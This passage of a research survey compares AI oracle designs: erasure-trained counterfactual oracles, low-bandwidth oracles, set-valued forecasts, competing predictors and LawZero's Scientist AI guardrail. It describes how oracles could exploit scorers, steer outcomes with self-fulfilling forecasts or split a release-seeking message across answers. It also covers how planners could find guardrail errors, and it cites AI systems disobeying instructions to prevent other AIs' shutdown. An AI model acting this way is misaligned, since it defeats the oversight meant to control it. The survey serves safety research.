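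An oracle trained by erasure can't behave well in training and differently in use, because when it answers it can't tell whether the case will be used for training. An oracle trained only on past events might be able to tell. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects the design to an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which the system keeps learning while in use from a random sample of its own cases, selected only after it has handled them.

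Holtman proposes a version that never withholds an answer. The system learns a model of the real world, then makes an altered copy, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one. This makes learning harder, because the model has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen and the records contain no such cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version gets this data from real erasures. Holtman suggests learning instead from occasions when people received an answer to some other question, since that told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. For a question that everybody is following, such occasions may be rare or unrepresentative.

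### Where erasure can fail

The counterfactual design relies on the automatic scorer, which is the only thing that receives the oracle's output in an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scorer, which is a large assumption about a superintelligence. An output could exploit a fault in the scoring software, for instance, and nobody would notice, because the design forbids people to read the output.

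The designers can reduce this risk by making the scorer very simple. If the answer must be a number, and the scorer only subtracts it from a figure that comes from a separate source, the oracle has little to exploit. In Rubi and Johannes's description, the answer stays hidden only until the question is resolved, which would let people inspect erased answers afterwards. But a simple scorer can handle only simple answers. A program can compare a forecast profit with the accounts, but judging an essay on economic policy would take a person, or a program about as complicated as a person, and the oracle could learn to manipulate either.

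Scoring the oracle this way also limits which questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can give useful answers about whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer has been erased. A hospital would have to commit to running some trials without seeing the oracle's prediction. It couldn't ask what would happen under a policy that nobody would adopt without the oracle's advice.

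Relying on erasures also makes training slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, ten thousand questions yield a hundred training examples, and none is available until the event it concerns has happened. Raising the rate speeds up learning but leaves more people without an answer. Rubi and Johannes expect that those people would ask again, perhaps in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because if people always consult a second oracle after an erasure, the first one is no longer predicting a world without forecasts.

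Using several counterfactual oracles can defeat the design even if everyone follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody sees its own answer but everybody sees the other's. In the example of the company that would earn 6, suppose that investors who miss one forecast react to the other in the usual way. If one oracle announces 6, the other's correct answer is 7.8. If the other announces that, the first's correct answer becomes 8.88, and so on up the table. Both forecasts are correct only when both are 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the counterfactual design was meant to avoid. If a question has several self-consistent answers, as the one about the bank does, two counterfactual oracles could settle on the answer that causes a run.

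With two oracles, people want E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are erased. Developers could train for this by erasing all their oracles' answers on the same occasions, but competing companies would have to agree on a shared random draw. Rubi and Johannes also consider oracles that predict a world in which no oracle exists. People in that world would have a strong reason to build one, so the oracle might have to predict its own replacement. If oracles are impossible there, that world is very unlike ours, and nobody knows how to produce training examples from it. They also suggest a simpler design, in which the oracle predicts what would happen if a basic program with fixed probabilities answered in its place.

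The oracle also has to be myopic. Rubi and Johannes note that hiding some answers doesn't stop a non-myopic oracle from distorting the others to get easier questions later. Erasure training would probably produce an oracle that knows people read most of its answers but predicts what would happen if they didn't. Rubi and Johannes would prefer one that doesn't know it has readers, since it would have no reason to try to influence them. They concede that it would be hard to keep a capable system from knowing this, because it might work out that it has readers just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

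### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the possible answers. Before asking a question, people list the permitted answers and check that none could lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. That version is only as safe as the estimate is accurate, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the estimate against a system that understands people better than they understand themselves.

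The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose the asker lists five companies and wants to know whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names one, people read the answer and trade on it, and at the end of the week the oracle earns 1 if its choice came first, 0.75 if it came second, and so on down to 0. Because people watch what happens after the answer, the scoring need not be automatic, and the reward can even depend on someone's opinion. To find the most promising of several research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. An oracle rewarded this way may choose the project that will most impress the judges, but it can pick only from projects that people have already proposed.

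Restricting the oracle to a list of answers doesn't remove the incentive to steer. If the list for the bank question contains 40% and 95%, an oracle scored on accuracy will still choose 95% and cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on whether people hear them, or questions that are at least "top answer preserving", meaning that the same answer scores best whether or not people hear it.

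Suppose that, with no announcement, company A has a 60% chance of coming first, B 30% and C 10%. If naming a company raises its chance by 20 percentage points, the oracle would have an 80% chance of being right if it named A, 50% if it named B and 30% if it named C, so A remains the best answer. But C might be so small that a rush of buyers would make it almost certain to win. The oracle would then name C, and its answer would decide the result rather than predict it. To know whether a question is top answer preserving, the asker has to know roughly how people would react to each answer, which may be as hard to work out as the original question.

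The reward must also cover only the current answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over many answers, each of them harmless.

Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, because there are only 32 and they can examine every one. For a question with 1,024 possible answers, they could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the other 5. But the two halves together can form any of 1,024 messages, and checking the 32 possible halves doesn't show that those are safe. If neither oracle receives its reward until both have answered, each could supply half of a message that gets them released, and both would gain. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first oracle's answer, then rewarding the oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. This works only if people can verify half an answer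 by itself. They could verify the first half of a street address by seeing whether the street exists, but they usually can't test half of a password without the rest.

The low-bandwidth oracle is therefore most useful for choosing between options people already have. A hospital could give it 32 candidate compounds and learn which to test first. The hospital would not learn of a compound that no chemist had thought of, and such discoveries are much of the reason people want a superintelligence.

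### Reporting a range by a fixed rule

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual oracle's premise that nobody will read its answer. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the premise is false whenever the answer is useful to anyone. If the outcome depends on what the asker believes, the answer describes a different world from the one the asker lives in. The objection holds for the investor who wants to know the company's actual profit. It is weaker for warnings, because people want to know what would happen if nobody warned them.

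Heitzig would instead remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent answers. For the founder's startup, where 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent, a set-valued oracle would report a set of values rather than pick one.

It is hard to say which set the oracle should give. An obvious requirement is that the set should contain the true chance as it stands once people have heard the set. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this requirement. They have nothing in common, so no single smallest set meets it, and the oracle would still have to choose. The range from 0% to 100% also qualifies, but it gives the founder no information.

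Heitzig's stronger requirement covers everything that people might do with the answer. Someone who hears "between 10% and 40%" may settle on part of that range, such as "about 10%", and act on it. Or they may ignore the answer and behave as if the oracle had said nothing. Each set that the oracle could report has a reaction set, which contains the chance of success that would follow from each possible response. A report is strongly self-consistent if it equals its own reaction set, meaning that it includes every value that some response to it would bring about, and no others.

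A larger report permits every reading that a smaller report inside it permits, so its reaction set contains the smaller one's. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski shows that any operation on sets that preserves containment in this way leaves at least one set unchanged, and that one of the unchanged sets lies inside all the others. This smallest set can be found by taking every report that contains its own reaction set and keeping only the values that all of these reports share. The shared values form a report that also contains its own reaction set. The two are equal, because otherwise the reaction set would be a smaller report with the same property. Heitzig's oracle reports this smallest set.

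Unlike the older theorem for single numbers, this argument works when the reaction function has jumps, so an answer exists even for the bridge. If drivers' reactions to any range keep the chance of a jam between 20% and 80%, the smallest suitable interval runs from 20% to 80%. That interval is correct but not much help to a driver, who would learn more from the counterfactual oracle's answer of 80%.

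If the oracle may report only intervals, the calculation can be simple. The oracle starts with the value that would result if it said nothing, works out what value would result from announcing that one, and repeats this step with each new value. Heitzig proves that the correct interval runs from the starting value to the value this sequence approaches, provided two conditions hold. First, the outcome must change continuously with a single announced value and never fall as that value rises. Second, announcing an interval must not push the outcome outside the range that announcing its individual values would produce.

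Heitzig doesn't discuss Armstrong and O'Rourke's companies, but the method can be applied to the one that would earn 6. The proof for intervals concerns probabilities, and dividing profits between 0 and 25 by 25 turns them into numbers between 0 and 1. Any announcement between 0 and 25 keeps this company's profit in that range. The profit after announcing x is 4.2 + 0.6x, which rises steadily with x, so the first condition holds. The second holds too if we assume that investors react to the midpoint of a range, which the experiment doesn't specify. The sequence is then the one in the table, 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, and the oracle reports "between 6 and 10.5".

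Investors who act on the midpoint, 8.25, produce a profit of 9.15, which is inside the range. Those who believe only the lowest figure produce 7.8, and those who believe only the highest produce 10.5. However investors use the forecast, the profit is at least 7.8. The range includes its lowest two fifths only because the rule also has to cover investors who ignore the forecast, and because an interval can't have gaps.

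Heitzig's calculation for the startup shows why the conditions matter. The chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing, and vague answers unsettle people and pull the chance back towards 40%, which breaks the condition on ranges. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered single values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because nobody who starts from 40% would arrive there. Heitzig also defines a more even-handed version, the smallest suitable set that includes every self-consistent number, which for the startup runs from 10% to 90%. The designers have to choose between the two versions in advance, and the founder would draw very different conclusions from them.

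An oracle that follows a fixed rule can still cause harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper example, the self-consistent forecasts of a bank run were 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the chance of a run with no forecast were 70%, and Heitzig's conditions held. The oracle would then report "between 70% and 90%" and make a likely run even more likely. This would be bad for depositors, even though the oracle did not choose the outcome to improve its score.

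The rule also requires estimates of how people would react to answers that the oracle never gives. Only the announced answer has an observable outcome, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem. In the proposed design, a neural network predicts the reactions and is scored only on accuracy, while a separate search computes the report. Training must never adjust the network according to which report the search produced. If it did, the network could lower its error by biasing its estimates so that the search chose a report with easily predicted consequences. Preventing such adjustments in gradient descent might not be enough if the developer also compared whole systems by their track records, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied.

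### Making predictors compete

People can ask what would happen if they took each of several actions, rather than what will happen. If an answer affects the outcome only by changing what people do, fixing the action removes the effect. But the predictor can still influence which action people take. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, and Hudson starts from it.

Suppose a hospital can use treatment A, which cures half of all patients, or treatment B, which cures a quarter. A predictor forecasts the cure rate of each, and the hospital uses the one with the higher forecast. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative and values nearer to zero are better. If it reports honestly, the hospital uses A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A cures only 20%, the hospital uses B. The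 expected score then rises to −0.56 because B's results are easier to predict, but the patients' chance of a cure falls by half.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor removes the incentive to steer if the hospital always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to tell the predictor which ones are good. Rewarding the predictor according to how much the asker likes the result can solve the problem, but then someone has to specify the asker's values, a task that oracles were supposed to make unnecessary.

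Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the others' average. If the hospital chooses a treatment whose results are easier to predict, all their scores rise by the same amount, so their rewards don't change. Hudson combines this with an optimistic decision rule, under which the hospital takes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and picks the treatment whose forecast is best.

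If the hospital consults two predictors and both claim that A cures only 20%, it uses B and both score zero. Either predictor could do better by reporting the true 50%, which would lead the hospital to use A. The honest predictor would then have an expected score of −0.69 against its rival's −0.92, a lead of about 0.22. If both instead claim that B cures 90%, either can switch to the true 25% without changing the hospital's choice, because the rival's forecast still makes B look best. The honest predictor then leads by about 1.19. Some predictor can always gain by correcting a false forecast that affects the choice. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its own report, the hospital chooses the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest.

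Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones like this can guarantee the result, so developers should not expect the right incentive to arise by accident. Companies that sell rival oracles compete, but if each oracle is scored on its own accuracy, it still scores better when the world is easier to predict.

Forecasts for the rejected actions are less reliable, because nobody observes what those actions would have done. A predictor can misstate them somewhat without penalty. If a hospital occasionally picks at random among the treatments it finds acceptable, the predictors have a strict incentive to give honest forecasts for all of those treatments. An earlier scheme by Yiling Chen and colleagues required some chance of taking every action, including disastrous ones.

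The asker also has to describe the actions in enough detail, because if "use treatment A" leaves the dose open, a forecast can still influence the dose. This much detail might produce thousands of options, but the asker can split them into two equal groups, keep the better group and repeat, which reduces 1,024 options to one in ten rounds. Hudson proves that the predictors still have no incentive to mislead when earlier forecasts affect which questions come later.

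In the experiments, small neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes, for a simulated decision-maker. Hudson deliberately let training take account of how each forecast affected the decision. Networks with an ordinary objective became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, at which point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy and results both kept improving. Hudson then took networks that had already learned to manipulate and retrained them on a zero-sum contest between two different forecasts from the same network. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely than retraining in a setting where forecasts had no effect. The experiments show that the method can work when the incentive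 to steer is strong, but they tested it only in a very small artificial world.

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor knew more than its rival about treatment B, it could expect to win whenever the hospital used B, so it would again gain from steering the hospital towards B. Hudson is less worried about this when both forecasts come from the same model, and lists weaker assumptions as future work. But using the same model creates a different problem. The proofs also assume that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed. A predictor that expected its copy to reason exactly as it did, and so to match whatever it reported, would have no incentive to report the truth, because two identical forecasts always score zero. Hudson's small networks could not reason about their copies, so the experiments don't show how a more capable model would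 behave.

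## Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor that never comes to prefer one outcome to another. Counterfactual oracles and competing predictors instead start with a system that would steer events if it gained by doing so, and remove the gain. The Scientist AI is the most developed current proposal for an oracle. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it without mathematics, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that it would be safe.

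Rubi and Johannes's ideal was an oracle that ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing what to predict. LawZero wants a predictor that can forecast those effects like any other fact about the world, but whose training gives it no reason to prefer one effect over another.

### Limiting agency

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A kitchen scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to predict labels accurately has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers penalize errors on one label twice as heavily as errors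 on the others. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and draw inferences efficiently.

Removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness greatly reduces the danger, so LawZero aims to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. Affordances are roughly what a system can output, and goal-directedness is roughly what selects the output. Oracle designs have always limited affordances, but a superintelligence that can only output text could still do harm by persuading people, as Armstrong worried. Most of LawZero's design therefore concerns goal-directedness.

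Bengio's main concern is goals that nobody specified. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he traced them to two stages of current training. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people, who want to survive and to protect others like them. Reward training then favours answers that people approve of, and a system can pick up further aims that help it earn approval. As evidence for the role of imitation, he cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to keep other AI systems from being shut down. Rewards alone do not obviously explain that behaviour, but imitation might. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was surprised that Bengio emphasised imitation so much when companies were openly training their models to pursue goals, and Bengio said he worried about both.

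### Separating claims from facts

The first change, contextualization, is to the training data. It rewrites a sentence "X" from some document as "source S said X", with the date and place if known. The rewritten sentence is true even if X is false. Whether X is true becomes a latent variable, which the data don't record and the system has to infer.

Suppose the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat. A model that learns to continue text would become more likely to write that the Earth is flat, and every new page would make the problem worse. The Scientist AI would instead receive records such as "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". Its task is to explain why those records exist. Bayes' rule shows how the explanation could go:

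odds of flat after the pages = odds of flat before × (chance of the pages if flat ÷ chance of the pages if round).

If the society's members would write the same pages whatever the Earth's shape, the ratio in brackets is 1, and even a million pages don't change the odds. The system still learns about the society from them. A satellite's measured orbit would be far more likely if the Earth were round, so it changes the odds a great deal.

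Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Claims in scientific papers usually count as things that somebody said. In history or psychology, this leaves almost no plain facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to consider "X is true" as one possible part of the explanation whenever a source asserts X, and to give it a probability. The system then gets practice at judging facts even in fields where it sees only claims. People can later ask about X in the form reserved for facts, and should get the system's own estimate instead of what a person would probably say.

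It is uncertain whether the factual form will keep its ordinary meaning. When an audience member asked Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the risk that a latent variable's meaning could drift from the words that name it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would fit badly with the many paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions that involve the same words. They list this as an assumption and suggest testing it by checking that a system's answers agree when the same question is worded differently. They give requirements for contextualization but no finished procedure.

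Statements of value get no special treatment. "Torture is wrong" enters the data as something a particular person said, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth. The system would not supply the full account of human values that Muehlhauser thought an advisor needs.

### The target of training

The system learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with some initial beliefs and updating them on all the evidence. If P₀ is the prior, Dₙ the data, and y a statement whose probability someone wants to know given x, the target is

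Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The prior gives more weight to theories with short descriptions. The training loss is zero when the system's answers match the posterior derived from this prior on every question, and positive otherwise.

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior and the data, not on its consequences. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or insufficient. Suppose two theories have equal priors and explain all past observations equally well, but one gives a drug an 80% chance of working and the other gives it 20%. A scientist would want to run an experiment to decide between the theories. The Scientist AI would have no drive to do so, and would report the posterior probability of 50%.

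Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly, so the real predictor would only approximate it. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be reliable. It might still reply "unknown" to questions it could have answered, which leaves part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge unsolved.

Hard questions also need intermediate reasoning, which LawZero divides between two components. A generator proposes hypotheses and lines of argument, and a neutral estimator gives each proposed statement a probability. For example, a hospital might ask whether a compound will help a patient. The generator proposes that the compound may block a certain protein, and the estimator gives this hypothesis a 60% probability. It also gives the patient a 50% chance of improving if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The overall chance of improvement is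 then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%. The hospital can see the hypothesis as well as the final probability.

Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only from the estimator. A generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them fairly. They compare this with proof systems in computer science, where a weak but trustworthy checker can make good use of advice from a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The comparison is weaker outside mathematics, because a checker can verify each line of a formal proof, while the estimator has only its own learned probabilities. A generator could also mislead by leaving out the hypothesis that matters.

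### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence invariance requires that training not favour a predictor because of what happens when people use it. The data are fixed before training starts. Developers may not feed the results of the predictor's answers back into the same training run, or choose between saved versions of the model by how they performed in use. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it when its forecasts differ from the posterior, but not for the consequences its answers cause.

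The rule would have excluded the population-based selection that taught Krueger and colleagues' learners to make their later predictions easier. However, developers may add the results of earlier answers to a later model's training data, so the repeated updating that Oesterheld and colleagues described could still settle on a forecast that causes a bank run. A rule about a single training run also cannot stop customers from choosing between rival companies' predictors by track record, which also selects for consequences.

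Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Their definition uses relabellings of future events that change neither the past nor the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for all future coin tosses. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the question is relabelled in any of these ways. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike.

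In their main example, a number moves one step left or right at each turn. If the predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor can steer the number and still be accurate. It could bring the number to 5 and hold it there by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. That would mean announcing 75% at both 3 and −3. But swapping left and right leaves the world's rules unchanged, so an invariant predictor that announces 75% at 3 has to announce 25% at −3, and can't steer towards 5 from both positions.

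The predictor could, however, steer the number towards 0. Announcing 75% at −3 and 25% at 3 pulls the number to the middle and satisfies the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. The protection depends on how many symmetries the world has, and few real outcomes mirror each other as exactly as 5 and −5 do. For example, a bank's failure is not interchangeable with its survival.

### Predicting its own influence

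A predictor that ignores how its answers affect the outcome will make systematic errors, as the counterfactual oracle did, but one that accounts for this effect might choose answers that make themselves true. To address this, Fornasiere and colleagues train the predictor on questions of the form "If you were to answer q, what would the probability of the event be?"

The answers to these questions for different values of q make up the reaction function. The predictor would estimate the effect of each announcement without choosing which one to make.

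A scaffold makes this choice. It is ordinary, inspectable program code around the predictor, and it looks for a self-consistent answer. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues let it choose the one with the lower predicted chance of harm, which in the earlier bank example is 40% rather than 95%. If there is none, it can announce the value that comes closest. In the earlier bridge example, which has no self-consistent forecast, that value is 50%. This answer would be 30 percentage points too high, and a more accurate predictor would not reduce the error.

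Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a different rule, which is to pick the self-consistent answer that commits least about the future. In the newspaper example, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent forecasts of a bank run, their rule would presumably give 60%, the least certain of the three, while the safety rule would give 10%. Depositors would do better under the safety rule, but someone first has to decide what counts as harm, and the system as a whole then steers events, though openly.

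All this requires the predictor to answer the "if you were to answer q" questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose adding small artificial cases to the data in which a prediction affects its own outcome. They also assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. Artificial cases could teach a system that announcements have effects, but they would teach it much less about how a country's depositors would react to a warning from a superintelligence they had come to trust, since nothing like that has happened. Heitzig's set-valued oracle needs the same estimates.

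### The predictor as a guardrail

LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail that predicts the harm an action would cause and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. It could check the Scientist AI's own answers or the actions of another company's agent.

The guardrail screens an answer by comparing the chance of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the chance if it gives none. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. An answer that raises this chance from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.7, and one that raises it from 0.1% to 1% increases them by about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would release the first answer and withhold the second, although the first adds slightly more to the chance of harm. The measure depends mainly on the factor by which the risk grows, so the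 guardrail is strictest about answers that make a remote danger much more likely.

Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would become about 148 times higher, though no single answer came near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would also need a limit on the total increase. They also assume that saying nothing is safe, which isn't true when a hospital is waiting for a warning.

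Companies already use AI models to monitor their agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that small monitors may be too weak to catch a more capable agent, while a large language model may have hidden goals. An honest predictor would avoid the second problem. Wiblin estimated that building one as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thought a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm.

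### The safety argument

Even if the posterior is a good target, training starts from a random network and might pass through, or stop at, a dangerous predictor. The formal argument addresses this risk for a harmful event that people have specified, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit. Since the predictor also supplies the guardrail's estimates, a dangerous one would have to misjudge the harm of its own answers.

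The argument runs as follows:

1. Causing the harms in question requires the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, or to make very large errors.
2. Among randomly initialised predictors with the same training loss, at most a tiny fraction R are dangerous, whatever that loss is.
3. Training never rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of using it.
4. Training therefore multiplies the dangerous fraction at any given loss by no more than a modest factor C.
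5. The ideal posterior is itself safe when used behind the guardrail.
6. Conclusion: at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, which is very small.

The bound follows from the premises once predictors are sorted into narrow bands by loss. In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at R or less, and training multiplies it by at most C. The average over all bands therefore can't exceed C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection.

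Premise 1 limits which harms the argument covers, and premise 3 is a rule that developers would have to follow. The argument rests on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare, that C is modest and that the ideal posterior is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is simple algebra once one grants the limit on C, and that nobody can compute R or C directly. LawZero's public statement about the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also describes it as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

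For readers who doubt the limit on C, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it ends up safe if the posterior is safe. This result doesn't need the assumptions about R and C, but it doesn't establish whether the predictor is safe at any stage a developer could reach.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio's talk illustrates the rarity with Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, and winning takes about a hundred good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues make a similar estimate for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the guardrail would have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users for all of them to be severely harmed. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the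 fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They support this with a geometric picture in which each possible question is a dimension and the errors form an arrow whose length depends on the predictor's loss. If the arrow points in a random direction in a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for some harm, then on average 1% of its squared length lies in those 10,000. If causing the harm took 10% of the squared length, their formula gives a probability below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰.

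All these numbers depend on errors falling more or less at random, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause. For example, a guardrail that has learned to treat calm, clinical language as a sign of safety could misjudge all 10,000 replies because of that one flaw. If one predictor in a thousand at some level of loss had this flaw, and the flaw was enough to let the harm through, R would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume independent errors, and that harm could become much less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share. They also require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, so that a flaw like this one would raise the loss and training would tend to correct it, which is a reasonable defence against flaws that the training questions expose.

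The Go example also shows how much depends on C. Networks that win at Go are just as rare among random networks, yet developers produce them routinely because training rewards winning. Rarity at the start protects people only if training doesn't push networks towards danger. Consequence invariance removes the direct push, but an indirect one could remain if a feature that training favours, such as a compact representation of the world, happened to correlate with underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues expect such accidental links to be weak, and suggest looking for them by testing whether quantities that affect training, such as the size of its corrections, can predict which networks are dangerous.

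They also propose training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Sampling is also difficult at the low losses that matter most. A random network almost never predicts the world well, so researchers can't draw random networks until they have a sample of accurate ones.

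A network might also develop a goal-seeking process of its own that gives good explanations and lies only about safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they already consider rare. The reply is consistent with their argument, but it adds no new evidence that such patterns are rare.

### What the argument leaves out

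The argument covers only harm from the predictor developing its own aims. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people, which Fornasiere and colleagues would reduce by restricting who can use the system and what they can ask. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, and that preventing such a seizure would take international agreements.

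The argument also does not cover honest mistakes. If the data contain no evidence that a compound is toxic, the posterior will underestimate the danger, and so will a predictor that copies it perfectly. The argument does not cover the use of several predictors at once either. In that situation, two counterfactual oracles could reinforce each other's forecasts.

The largest exclusion is any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor. Building one could be simple. A program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the most promising one. Bengio used to present the Scientist AI mainly as a safe oracle, but he now plans to build an agent in roughly this way. He argues that the agent's goals would then be written in code and questions that people can read, instead of hidden in a network.

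Making goals explicit doesn't stop a search for plans from finding the guardrail's errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, that may be tolerable when harmful plans seldom come up. But a planner that tried ten thousand harmful plans would find about ten that pass, each an isolated error of the kind that the safety argument sets aside.

Bengio replies that the guardrail can estimate its own uncertainty and reject plans it can't judge reliably. He also says developers can train the planner and the guardrail together, as one network answering two kinds of question, so that the planner never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak spots. He called the fully adversarial case, in which somebody builds an agent to defeat the guardrail, "hopeless". An agent that another company trained separately could come close to that case if it had learned from the guardrail's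 past rejections. LawZero's first planned use is therefore harder to protect than the system it hopes to build later.

Some critics doubt that a passive predictor could compete, because science depends on experiments and on looking things up. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or the scaffold can do both and pass the results to the predictor as further evidence. Letting the predictor itself act and training it on the results would break consequence invariance, so the safety argument would no longer apply.

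### Whether it could arrive in time

According to Wiblin, critics also object that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered that the method uses the same kind of network, raw text, hardware and basic training techniques as current models, and changes only the training objective and the form of the data. He wants a plan that yields something useful whenever time runs out, starting with a rough guardrail. He also thinks that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying more than one approach. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that the research will finish in time.

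Bengio conceded that the agent version would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, which LawZero can't afford. The Digital Speaker, a commentator's blog, put the nonprofit's launch funding at $30 million, while Wiblin said the leading companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars between them. Bengio hopes that small demonstrations will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for larger ones. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

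The quickest way to demonstrate the method would be to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could show whether the method improves honesty and reasoning. But their safety argument assumes that the predictor starts from random parameter values. An existing language model has already learned to imitate human writing, and possibly the human drives that the Scientist AI is supposed to avoid, so the argument would not cover a guardrail built from one.

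## Tools that show a plan and leave the action to people

LawZero's approach depends on a new way of training. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested a simpler change, in which the system works out the best plan but has no instruction to carry it out. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, because he thought it assumed that any very capable AI would be an agent.

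### Calculate, then display

The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique. Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a chosen quantity P, based on a set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows a person what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P.

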